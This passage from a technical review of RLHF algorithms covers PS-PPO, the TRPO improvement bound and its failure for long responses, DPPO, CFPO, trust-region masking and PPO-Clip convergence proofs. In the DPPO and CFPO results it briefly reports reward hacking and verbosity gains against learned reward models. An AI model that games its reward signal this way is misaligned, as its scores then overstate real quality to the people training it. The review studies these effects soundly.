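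plus the score of an ordinary reward model at the last token. Zhong and colleagues add that score to prevent extremely long or short responses, so this part of the formula is a practical correction.

Zhong and colleagues also offer two theoretical results. The first concerns the search for the best response of length $H$ with a vocabulary of $A$ tokens. With only a score for the whole response, the search may have to try all $A^H$ responses. With exact token rewards, it has to try $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$, where $\xi$ is small if a strong model gives the best response a high probability. With two tokens, length three and $\xi=1$, that means four responses instead of eight. The second result bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the optimum, but it applies to a different procedure, which assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, subtracts a margin for uncertainty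 and then computes the optimal policy exactly. The version that Zhong and colleagues ran omits the linear reward and the margin, and uses PPO instead of an exact solution.

PS-PPO (prefix-sampling PPO), from June 2026, reduces the cost of each update. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, observed that the first part of a mathematical solution often settles whether the answer will be right, yet methods without a critic compute gradients for every token. PS-PPO generates and scores the complete response, draws a random cut-off $h$, and computes gradients only for the tokens up to that point. If $\xi_t$ is now the probability that the cut-off falls at token $t$ or later, the gradient estimate for one response is

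$$\hat g=\sum_{t=1}^{h}\frac{1}{\xi_t}\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

In PS-PPO, a token that is kept one time in ten counts ten times as much when it is kept, so the gradient estimate, averaged over cut-offs, equals the gradient for the complete response. This derivation shows only that the estimate matches the full update on average, so any bias already in that update, for example from GRPO's normalisation, remains.

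The reweighting adds variance, roughly in proportion to $1/\xi_t-1$ for each token, or 9 for the token kept one time in ten. Hwang and Kim choose the probabilities to limit this variance for a given average number of kept tokens, 128 in their main runs. To do this, they ignore correlations between tokens, estimate gradient size from the model's last layer alone, and estimate the remaining uncertainty about the outcome with a formula for rewards of 0 or 1. Poor approximations make the update noisier but leave its average correct. The uncertainty formula fits the verifiable mathematical rewards in their main experiments better than the continuous scores of a reward model.

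### The reasons side by side

None of these twelve variants came from a theorem showing that the complete algorithm, as run, improves the policy. The proofs for ReMax, RLOO and PS-PPO come closest to covering the algorithm as run, but they mainly show that a gradient estimate is unbiased. For P3O, APA and RTO, the mathematics applies to an idealised version, and the implementation adds clipping, drops a constant or substitutes another model. DPPO, CFPO and KLQ start more directly from theory, the first two from the policy improvement bound behind PPO and KLQ from the KL-penalised objective.

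| Variant | Part changed | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMax | Advantage: greedy response as baseline | The critic is expensive and RLHF has little need of it | Cost saving, with a proof that the gradient is unbiased |
| RLOO | Advantage: mean of the other responses as baseline | Four models are costly, and a pretrained start makes large, noisy updates rare | Cost saving and a hypothesis, with an unbiased estimator |
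| GRPO | Advantage: group mean and standard deviation | The critic is costly and hard to train, and reward models learn from comparisons | Cost saving and analogy; no derivation for the division |
| REINFORCE++ | Advantage: normalisation over the batch | Normalising within a group is biased and unstable | Derivation of a fault in GRPO, under Gaussian rewards |
| DAPO | Clipping: higher upper limit | Entropy collapsed, and unlikely tokens could not rise | Observed failure |
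| CISPO | Clipping: capped weight, no discarded tokens | Clipping removed rare words that redirect reasoning | Observed failure |
| GSPO | Ratio and clipping: one length-normalised ratio per response | Token ratios are unstable, and rewards belong to responses | Observed failure and analogy |
| PPO-ptx | Objective: pretraining loss added | Models got worse at public language tests | Observed failure |
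| P3O | Loss: differences between paired rewards | Equivalent reward models should have equal effects | Derivation, before clipping |
| APA | Loss: squared error on log probabilities | PPO was unstable and collapsed onto few outputs | Observed failure, with an approximate derivation |
| RTO | Reward: token scores from a DPO model | One score at the end gives PPO too little information | Derivation for an idealised version |
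| PS-PPO | Update: gradients on a sampled prefix | Late tokens cost computation and often add little | Cost saving, with a proof that truncation adds no bias |

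## The policy improvement bound behind PPO and what clipping keeps of it

PPO derives from a theorem that gives a lower bound on the change in expected reward when one policy replaces another. The bound gets weaker as the two policies differ more. Researchers often cite the theorem to justify clipping. Two variants from 2026, DPPO and CFPO, replace clipping to follow the theorem more closely.

### From an identity to a guarantee

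Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. Let $A_{\text{old}}$ be the exact advantage under the old policy. In 2002 Kakade and Langford published the performance difference identity:

$$\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,y_t)\Big].$$

The proof uses the fact that an advantage equals $r_t+\gamma V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})-V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$ on average. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and summing over $t$ cancels the intermediate values. This leaves the total discounted reward that the new policy collects minus $V_{\text{old}}(s_0)$, the average that the old policy would have collected from the same prompt.

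It follows that an update cannot lower the reward if the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state. As *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO) points out, estimation and approximation errors usually make some states worse. The identity then weighs gains against losses according to how often the *new* policy reaches each state, but the training batch contains only text from the old policy. TRPO therefore keeps the old policy's states and reweights the tokens:

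$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\rho_t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,y_t)\Big].$$

This surrogate has the same gradient as $\eta$ at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises $L$ also raises $\eta$. The gradient does not determine how small the step has to be.

The surrogate can overestimate the benefit of an update, as an example with two-token responses shows. The first token is a or b, the second is c or d, and only "ac" and "bd" earn a reward of 1. The old policy starts with b 10 per cent of the time and then picks c or d with equal probability. The update makes b more common and makes c more likely after either first token, which raises the expected reward after a and lowers it after b. Under the old policy, both first tokens lead to an average reward of 0.5, so the surrogate doesn't account for the shift towards b.

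| Update | Probability of b | Probability of c | Surrogate | PPO's clipped objective, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | True change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.0152 |
| Large | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.07 | −0.04 |

TRPO's theorem limits this error. Let $D_{\max}$ be the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token distributions in any state, and $A_{\max}$ the largest absolute advantage. Then

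$$\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})\;\ge\; L(\pi)-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\max}^2.$$

The square comes from imagining that both policies draw their tokens with the same random numbers. If their distributions differ by at most $D_{\max}$, we can arrange the draws so that the policies disagree at any step with probability at most $D_{\max}$. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement, so an error requires a second one, and two disagreements have a probability of order $D_{\max}^2$. Kakade and Langford had already proved a bound of this form, but only for new policies that mix the old policy with another one in fixed proportions.

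Maximising the right-hand side cannot lower the true reward. Both the surrogate and the penalty are zero at $\pi=\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the maximum is at least zero, and the true change in reward is at least as large as that maximum. Repeating the step gives a sequence of policies that never get worse, provided that the advantages are exact and the maximisation succeeds.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* reports that the theoretical penalty in this procedure would make the steps very small, so TRPO replaces it with a fixed limit on the divergence. Limiting the divergence in every state was also impractical, so TRPO limits the average KL divergence over visited states. Later theory partly justifies using the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives an improvement bound that penalises an average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses such a bound to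 limit how much reward a TRPO step can lose, which is weaker than guaranteeing improvement.

### Why the bound fails for text

RLHF almost always uses $\gamma=1$, which makes the penalty's denominator zero. Values slightly below 1 do not help, because the factor in front of $A_{\max}D_{\max}^2$ is 39,600 at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 4 million at $\gamma=0.999$. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) expresses the same problem as a trust region with radius $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$. The radius is 0.0013 at $\gamma=0.99$ and zero at $\gamma=1$, where no update is permitted. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still cites the discounted bound as the basis for training language-model agents.

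The infinity arises because the theorem adds up errors over an endless episode, whereas a response ends. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive bounds for responses of at most $T$ tokens with no discounting and a single reward $R(y)$ at the end. They start by changing a response's probability from the old policy's to the new policy's one token at a time. This gives an exact identity, $\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})=L'(\pi)-\Delta$, with

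$$L'(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big],\qquad \Delta=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big].$$

The surrogate $L'$ treats each token's change as if the old policy wrote the rest of the response. The error $\Delta$ multiplies a change at one token by the change in everything after it. To bound the error, Qi and colleagues replace the reward by its largest absolute value, $\xi$. The average of $|\rho_t-1|$ is twice the total variation at token $t$, and the average size of the second bracket is twice the total variation between the two policies' continuations. With at most $D$ per token, the continuations differ by at most $(T-t)D$. Summing over $t$ gives the maximum-divergence bound:

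$$\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})\ge L'(\pi)-2\xi T(T-1)D^2.$$

Total variation can never exceed 1, so they can also replace the continuation term by 1. This gives the summed-divergence bound, where $D_t$ is the total variation at token $t$:

$$\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})\ge L'(\pi)-4\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t\Big].$$

For the small update in the two-token example, the largest total variation is 0.02 and the maximum-divergence penalty is 0.0016. The guaranteed gain is 0.0144, just below the true gain of 0.0152, so the theorem's bound is fairly tight at this length.

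The bounds are too loose to be useful at realistic response lengths. For a 500-token response with a reward of at most 1 in absolute value and a total variation of 0.01 at every token, the maximum-divergence penalty is $2\times500\times499\times0.01^2=49.9$, and the summed-divergence penalty is $4\times500\times0.01=20$. A policy change can alter the expected reward by at most 2, so neither bound guarantees anything. Reducing the maximum-divergence penalty to 0.1 would require a $D$ of about 0.00045. A token's probability could then rise from 50 per cent to at most 50.045 per cent, and the same limit would apply to every token in every context.

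The summed-divergence bound never guarantees an improvement, whatever the response length. Because the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ is twice the total variation, $L'$ is at most $2\xi$ times the summed total variation, while the penalty is $4\xi$ times the same sum. The bound can therefore only limit the loss, and the definition of total variation already gives a limit at least as good. Qi and colleagues recommend this bound as the tighter one for long responses, and it does grow more slowly with length. The same comparison of $L'$ with the penalty shows that the maximum-divergence bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D$ is below $1/(T-1)$, which is 0.002 for 500 tokens.

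More careful analysis tightens the bound, but it is still loose. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate a maximum-divergence penalty of 1,677 for 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token and rewards between 0 and 1. Their best new bound lowers the penalty to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the total variation is also known to be at most 0.005 per token. They describe the result as non-vacuous, but their example also assumes that the total variation between whole responses is 0.05, which already limits the change in expected reward to 0.05.

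In RLHF, a learned reward model's scores have no natural limit. The ReMax experiments produced scores as low as −14.25, and a $\xi$ of that size would make both penalties 14 times larger. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward function, but the reference penalty in $J$ depends on the policy being trained. If PPO calculates that penalty once, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the fixed-reward result overstates the change in $J$ by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$, which must also be subtracted.

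### What clipping measures

Clipping has a real connection to the theorem, through the formula for total variation at one token:

$$D_t=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho_t-1|\,\big].$$

PPO checks whether $|\rho_t-1|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ only for the token that the old policy sampled. Qi and colleagues describe this as estimating an average from a single sample. The estimate is noisy and depends heavily on the token's initial probability. In their example, a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although its probability changes by only about 0.01. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 changes by 0.19, but its ratio of 0.808 is inside the range.

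The theorem would not guarantee improvement even if clipping kept every token in the vocabulary between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old probability. The total variation distance between the old and new policies could still reach 0.1. For 500 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, the penalty would then be 4,990.

Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. It is not a lower bound on the true reward. In the two-token example, the large update gives a clipped objective of 0.07 and a surrogate of 0.16, but the true reward falls by 0.04. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) likewise notes that PPO without a KL term does not generally optimise a lower bound on the true reward, and so loses the improvement guarantee. PPO keeps the surrogate and the idea of staying close to the old policy, but whether its updates do stay close is an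 experimental question. Researchers have proved a statistical benefit of clipping in pretrained models, but by a different argument.

### DPPO: testing the distribution

Qi and colleagues' own algorithm, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), retains the structure of clipping but changes the test. It maximises the average of $\sum_t M_t\rho_t\hat A_t$, where the mask is

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat A_t(\rho_t-1)>0 \text{ and } D_t>\delta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

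The first condition, as in PPO, keeps any gradient that would bring the ratio back towards 1. The second holds when the whole next-token distribution has moved further than the threshold $\delta$.

Storing full distributions over the vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO estimates $D_t$ with either a binary or a top-K approximation. The binary approximation divides the vocabulary into the sampled token and everything else, which gives $|\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)|$. The top-K approximation tracks the 20 most probable tokens and the sampled one, and groups the rest into a single category. Qi and colleagues prove that neither estimate ever exceeds the true divergence, but both can understate it. For example, if the sampled token stays at 0.1 while two other tokens swap probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the true total variation is 0.7 and the binary estimate is zero.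 The top-K estimate would capture this change. In one RLHF run, the top 20 tokens held 99.4 per cent of the probability at the start and 99.9 per cent after 100 steps, so grouping the remaining tokens could introduce little error.

Qi and colleagues set DPPO's threshold $\delta$ to 0.15 in their stability tests and to 0.2 in most of the larger runs. At 0.2, the binary mask allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that served as the argument against clipping. PPO blocks further decreases once a token has lost a fifth of its probability, while DPPO blocks them only once the probability has fallen by 0.2 in absolute terms, which never happens sooner. For increases, DPPO is stricter than their clipped baseline only when the token's probability starts between about 0.74 and 0.8. So in these runs DPPO mainly loosens the limit on rare tokens and only marginally tightens it on common ones.

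Their experiments fit that reading. When they removed clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, training on mathematics with verifiable rewards became much faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit helped little, and removing only the lower limit sped up early progress, but entropy and performance then fell.

Some limit on updates is still necessary. In another test with verifiable rewards, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100 per cent. Methods with no mask, including CISPO, collapsed, while DPPO came close to 100 per cent. A version of DPPO that measured distance from probabilities recomputed by the training software, instead of those recorded during generation, also collapsed. Even a very weak mask stabilised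 training. It blocked updates only for tokens in bad responses whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5, which made up at most 0.5 per cent of all updates. Raising that threshold to 0.8 left training unstable. The boundary between stable and unstable training therefore lay far above any divergence at which the theorem applies.

Qi and colleagues then compared DPPO with CISPO and with GRPO using a raised upper clipping limit. In five larger configurations, they trained Qwen3 models with 8 or 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. They tested the models on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. DPPO learned faster and reached a higher final score than GRPO in all five configurations, and the baselines collapsed in some. The binary and top-K versions of DPPO performed about equally well in the configuration where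 Qi and colleagues compared them.

They also tested DPPO with a learned reward model, which is rarer in this line of work. They trained Gemma-2-9B-It on prompts from UltraFeedback and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts from HH-RLHF, using the same eight-billion-parameter reward model for both. In both cases, DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and reached a higher final level. To check whether answers had improved, they trained Qwen3 on UltraFeedback and evaluated it with AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language-model judge compares a system's answers with a baseline's. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

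| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Learned reward at step 150 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 59.39 | 69.38 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 36.70 | 77.05 | 72.20 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 51.32 | 80.90 | 79.93 | 2,003 |

DPPO's advantage under the reward model also holds under the judge, at least at step 150. By step 450 its reward had risen to 70.27, against 45.24 for GRPO, but Qi and colleagues report step 150 because later checkpoints scored worse on AlpacaEval, which they attribute to reward hacking. They therefore chose the checkpoint partly by its performance on the same benchmark they used to evaluate it. The comparison also matches the methods by number of steps, not by reward or distance from the reference policy, so some of DPPO's lead may come from being further along the same training path.

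### CFPO: a penalty in place of a cut-off

Clipping-free policy optimisation (CFPO) takes the opposite approach to rare tokens. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, adapted it from Simple Policy Optimization, a method for simulated environments. Each token contributes

$$\rho_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2.$$

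This expression peaks at $\rho_t=1+\varepsilon$ for a positive advantage and at $1-\varepsilon$ for a negative one, the same ratios at which clipping begins. Its slope changes gradually instead of dropping abruptly to zero there, as the clipped objective's does. With an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.2$, CFPO's slope with respect to the ratio is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3, so the gradient pushes a ratio above 1.2 back down.

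The theory behind CFPO replaces the maximum total variation with its average, which is related to $|\rho_t-1|$ through the formula for $D_t$. It still uses the discounted bound, with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator. A further theorem shows that the best policy under a total-variation limit has a lower bound at least as high as that of the best policy under a corresponding KL limit, but it doesn't establish which policy earns more reward.

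Squaring the ratio's deviation also magnifies the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in clipping. For the token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a positive advantage, the slope is −494 times the advantage. For the token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 with a negative advantage, the penalty nearly cancels the push to lower its probability further. DPPO and CFPO are both presented as justified by total variation, yet DPPO would not constrain the rare token, while CFPO would push its probability back down strongly.

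Çağatan and colleagues first tested CFPO on mathematics with verifiable rewards, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They varied the number of passes over each batch, since the two objectives have the same gradient when the policy takes only one step per batch. With two or four passes, GRPO and CFPO scored about the same on the MATH500 benchmark. With more passes, GRPO usually broke down first. When passes increased from four to sixteen, the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 77.4 to 8.0 per cent with GRPO, but only from 77.2 to 75.8 per cent with CFPO. The base model of the same size, however, fell to 20.6 per cent with CFPO at sixteen passes. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter base models did worse with CFPO than with GRPO at two and four passes.

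In runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence between successive policies was similar for GRPO and CFPO. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that larger policy shifts do not explain GRPO's instability. The improvement bound does not explain it either, since the bound depends only on the surrogate and the distance between policies.

Two alignment runs trained Llama-3-8B against a learned reward model using RLOO advantages, one with PPO's clipped objective and the other with CFPO's penalty. In the table, Arena-Hard is another judged comparison, IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and the last row averages six tests of general ability.

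| Measure | Before RLHF | Clipped objective | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 3.52 | 18.17 | 17.08 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 5.22 | 7.25 | 11.26 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| IFEval | 59.59 | 47.00 | 55.64 |
| General ability, average | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

The clipped run's answers grew longer as its reward rose, while the length of CFPO's answers stayed stable. Part of the clipped run's success therefore came from verbosity, which explains why the raw win rates are close but the length-controlled ones are not. CFPO also lost less of the model's earlier ability. These results are useful for RLHF, but they may reflect slower training more than a better trust region, since CFPO's reward rose more gradually. The reference penalty was also only 0.0001, 200 times smaller than in InstructGPT. A clipped run with a lower learning rate, an earlier stop or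 a stronger reference penalty might have kept its answers short too. Çağatan and colleagues used the software's default settings and did not tune either method.

### Neither variant controls the maximum divergence

The guarantee needs a limit on divergence in every context the policy could reach, but DPPO and CFPO check only the contexts in the batch. Li, Liu and colleagues give a simple example of why this is not enough. If the KL divergence is 1 in a single context that occurs with probability $p$, and zero everywhere else, the divergence summed over a response averages $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum over contexts remains 1.

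DPPO's mask also shares a weakness of clipping, since gradients from other tokens can still push a masked token's distribution further past the threshold. CFPO does pull tokens back, but it trades its penalty off against the advantage, so it doesn't limit how far they can move. Even if DPPO kept every context within its threshold, the bound would guarantee an improvement only for very short responses. With $\delta=0.2$ and a maximum reward of 1, the limit is five tokens, and the bound's penalty for a response of 16,384 tokens is about 21 million.

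Trust Region Masking (TRM), from Li, Liu and colleagues, is meant to follow the theorem more closely by discarding a whole response if any of its tokens exceeds a KL threshold. Its main guarantee still assumes that the threshold holds in all reachable contexts. The mask removes nothing when that assumption is true, so the guarantee does not apply when a response is discarded. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the share of accepted responses to check the assumption.

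Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a change at an early token affects every later token. In their bound, the weight on token $t$'s divergence is proportional to $T-t$, so a uniform threshold is too loose at the start and too strict at the end. Their method, CPPO, tightens the limit for early tokens and gives each response a budget for accumulated divergence. This improves the bound by a constant factor. With their settings for one model and 8,000 tokens, the penalty falls from about 2.9 million under DPPO's rule to about 360,000.

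Mao and colleagues, one of whom also worked on DPPO, also compared these rules on four Qwen3 models, using verifiable rewards in all runs. The scores are average percentages on three years of AIME.

| Rule | What it limits | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Sampled token's ratio | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| CISPO | Weight on the gradient only | 28.82 | 11.87 | 29.58 | collapsed |
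| DPPO | Divergence at each token | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| TRM, maximum | Largest divergence in a response | 25.21 | 9.72 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| TRM, average | Average divergence in a response | 26.87 | 11.70 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| CPPO | Divergence by position, plus a budget | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

DPPO still outscores GRPO in this comparison, although by only 0.28 points on the first model. CISPO, which does not stop token probabilities from moving, beats DPPO on the three smaller models but fails on the largest, where responses could also be twice as long. A method's score does not track how closely it follows the theorem. The version of TRM that tests the maximum divergence comes closest to the theorem's condition, yet it scores below GRPO on two of the four models and far below it on the largest.

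## Convergence proofs for PPO and their assumptions

The policy improvement bound covers a single update, while a convergence proof covers a whole run and can succeed even where the bound fails. For PPO as a general algorithm, some proofs show convergence to the best possible policy, but only after changing PPO heavily. Others keep its clipped gradient steps and show convergence only to a stationary point, where the gradient of the expected reward is zero.

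A small gradient is weak evidence of a good policy. Suppose a policy with one parameter $\theta$ chooses between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and picks the better one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected reward is $p$ and its gradient is $p(1-p)$. The gradient is about 0.001 whether the policy picks the better response 99.9 per cent of the time or 0.1 per cent of the time.

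In this section, $T$ counts iterations or updates, $H$ is the number of tokens in a response, $K$ is the number of steps on each batch, and $\alpha$ is the policy's learning rate. The objective is the expected reward $\eta$, without the reference penalty.

### A KL penalty and very wide networks

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, analysed the version of PPO that penalises distance from the previous policy instead of clipping. If $Q_k$ is the critic's estimate of the reward that follows each action and $c$ is the price of a large step, the ideal update has a closed form:

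$$\hat\pi_{k+1}(y\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(y\mid s)\,e^{\,Q_k(s,y)/c}.$$

The algorithm then trains a network to match this target by minimising a squared error. The probability ratio no longer appears at this stage, so the algorithm never updates the network with a PPO gradient step.

The proof tracks the KL divergence from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ to the current one, averaged over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. One exact update lowers this divergence by at least $(1-\gamma)g_k/c-M/c^2$, where $g_k$ is the current shortfall in reward and $M$ is a constant that bounds how far one update can overshoot. The run starts from a uniform policy, so the divergence is at most $\log|\mathcal A|$ at the start, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. It can never fall below zero. Adding up $T$ updates therefore gives

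$$\frac1T\sum_{k} g_k\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{c\log|\mathcal A|}{T}+\frac{M}{c}\right).$$

A large penalty $c$ slows progress, and a small one lets updates overshoot. Setting $c$ in proportion to $\sqrt T$ balances the two terms, and the shortfall of the best policy in the run then shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The result does not identify which iteration produced that policy.

The remaining work is to show that networks can carry out these updates accurately enough. Liu and colleagues use two-layer networks, train only the input weights, and keep those weights close to their random starting values. They assume that such a network can represent the value function of every policy. The width of the policy network must also grow at least like $T^6$. For a run of 500 iterations, about the length of the InstructGPT run, $T^6$ is $1.6\times10^{16}$, roughly 90,000 times the number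 of parameters in GPT-3, before including the other factors in the width requirement. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) adds that the assumptions in proofs of this type hold only for certain families of policy parametrisation.

### Clipping as a hinge loss

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to clipping, following a 2021 preprint, *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*. It relates the clipped objective to the hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers. For a label $z$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a classifier output $f$, the hinge loss is $\max(0,\varepsilon-zf)$. It is zero when the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least the margin $\varepsilon$.

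For a token with a positive advantage, the clipped objective is $\hat A\min(\rho,1+\varepsilon)$. This equals the constant $(1+\varepsilon)\hat A$ minus $\hat A\max(0,\,1+\varepsilon-\rho)$. For a negative advantage, the objective is $-|\hat A|\max(\rho,1-\varepsilon)$, which equals the constant $-(1-\varepsilon)|\hat A|$ minus $|\hat A|\max(0,\,\rho-1+\varepsilon)$. One formula covers both cases:

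$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A\big)=\hat A+\varepsilon|\hat A|-|\hat A|\,\max\big(0,\ \varepsilon-\mathrm{sign}(\hat A)(\rho-1)\big).$$

The first two terms do not depend on the new policy, so maximising the clipped objective is the same as minimising a weighted hinge loss. The label is the direction in which the token's probability should move, the classifier output $\rho-1$ is the direction in which it has moved, and the weight is the size of the advantage. For example, with an advantage of 1, a ratio of 0.7 and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the hinge loss is 0.5 and the objective is $1.2-0.5=0.7$, which matches the direct calculation.

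Huang and colleagues use this view to explain why PPO tolerates an inaccurate critic. A good critic gets the sign of an advantage wrong mostly when the advantage is close to zero, and tokens with near-zero advantages have little weight. The argument is weaker for GRPO, whose normalisation can give these tokens a large weight.

Replacing $\rho-1$ in the hinge loss with any other measure of how far the policy has moved gives another variant. One tested variant uses the difference $\pi_\theta-\pi_{\text{old}}$, which stops updates under the same condition as DPPO's binary mask but weights the gradients differently.

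Their first theorem assumes exact advantages and a policy stored as a table of probabilities. If every state and action appears in infinitely many batches, and no batch contains the same state twice, the policy's value converges to the optimum in every state. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

The second theorem covers neural networks and again separates the search for a better policy from the training of the network. The search takes $K$ steps of mirror descent on the hinge loss. Each step multiplies an unclipped token's probability by $e^{\alpha\hat A}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A two-layer network then learns to match the result by regression on uniformly sampled actions. The theorem assumes that the critic's network can represent the value function of every policy, and that the optimal policy does not visit any state far more often than the policies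 in the run do. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt T$, the shortfall of the best policy in the run again shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

Huang and colleagues were surprised to find that the clipping range affects only the constant in this bound and not the rate. This is because the learning rate is small. If no advantage exceeds $A$ in size, $K$ steps keep every ratio between $e^{-2KA/\sqrt T}$ and $e^{2KA/\sqrt T}$. With ten steps and advantages of at most 1, no ratio can reach 1.2 in a run longer than about 12,000 iterations, so clipping never takes effect. The theorem shows that an algorithm with clipping converges, but in long runs the learning rate, rather than clipping, keeps the ratios near 1. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explicitly relies on the ratios staying unclipped, which happens with wide clipping limits and KL regularisation, so the unclipped algorithm's guarantee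 also applies to the clipped one.

### Gradient steps on the clipped objective

Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, analysed an algorithm much closer to the one used in practice. It keeps PPO's basic cycle, including several gradient steps on the clipped objective for each batch. It uses no regression towards a target policy and places no requirement on the width of the network.

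Jin and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that each action's probability is a smooth function of the parameters, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. Earlier work on policy gradients usually assumed that the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ is bounded. Jin and colleagues give a simple two-parameter policy that violates this older assumption but satisfies their smoothness assumption.

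The proof compares each gradient on a batch with the first, which is an ordinary policy gradient. Later gradients differ because the policy has moved and because clipping has removed some tokens. The difference due to the policy's movement is proportional to the distance moved, so small steps control it. Small steps also limit the effect of clipping, because smoothness implies that the gradient of a probability $\pi$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt\pi$. A token can then leave the clipping range after a small step only if its probability was already small, and such tokens contribute little to the average. DAPO reports a similar pattern at the upper clipping limit in practice.

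If the learning rates shrink to zero but their sum is infinite, the gradient repeatedly comes close to zero, up to an error set by the bias $\phi$ in the sampling and the advantages. If $\phi$ is zero from some point on and the squared learning rates have a finite sum, the gradient converges to zero with probability one. The average squared gradient is of order $\sum\tilde\alpha_t^2/\sum\tilde\alpha_t$ plus a term for the bias, where $\tilde\alpha_t$ is the sum of the learning rates used on batch $t$. For $\tilde\alpha_t=1/\sqrt t$, the first term is about $\log T/\sqrt T$. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a faster rate, $1/T$, for the smallest squared gradient of a clipped algorithm in robot-style control, but it assumes exact expectations and therefore no sampling noise.

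Jin and colleagues suggest that PPO can beat plain policy gradient when data is hard to generate, because it takes several steps on each batch. Their bound does not establish this, because it depends only on the sum of the learning rates on each batch, so ten steps of size $\alpha$ get the same bound as one policy-gradient step of size $10\alpha$. The theorem does show that clipping causes no lasting harm when the steps shrink. The proof takes the critic's bias as given instead of modeling how the critic learns. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether the stationary points are good policies.

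### Policy, critic and reused batches together

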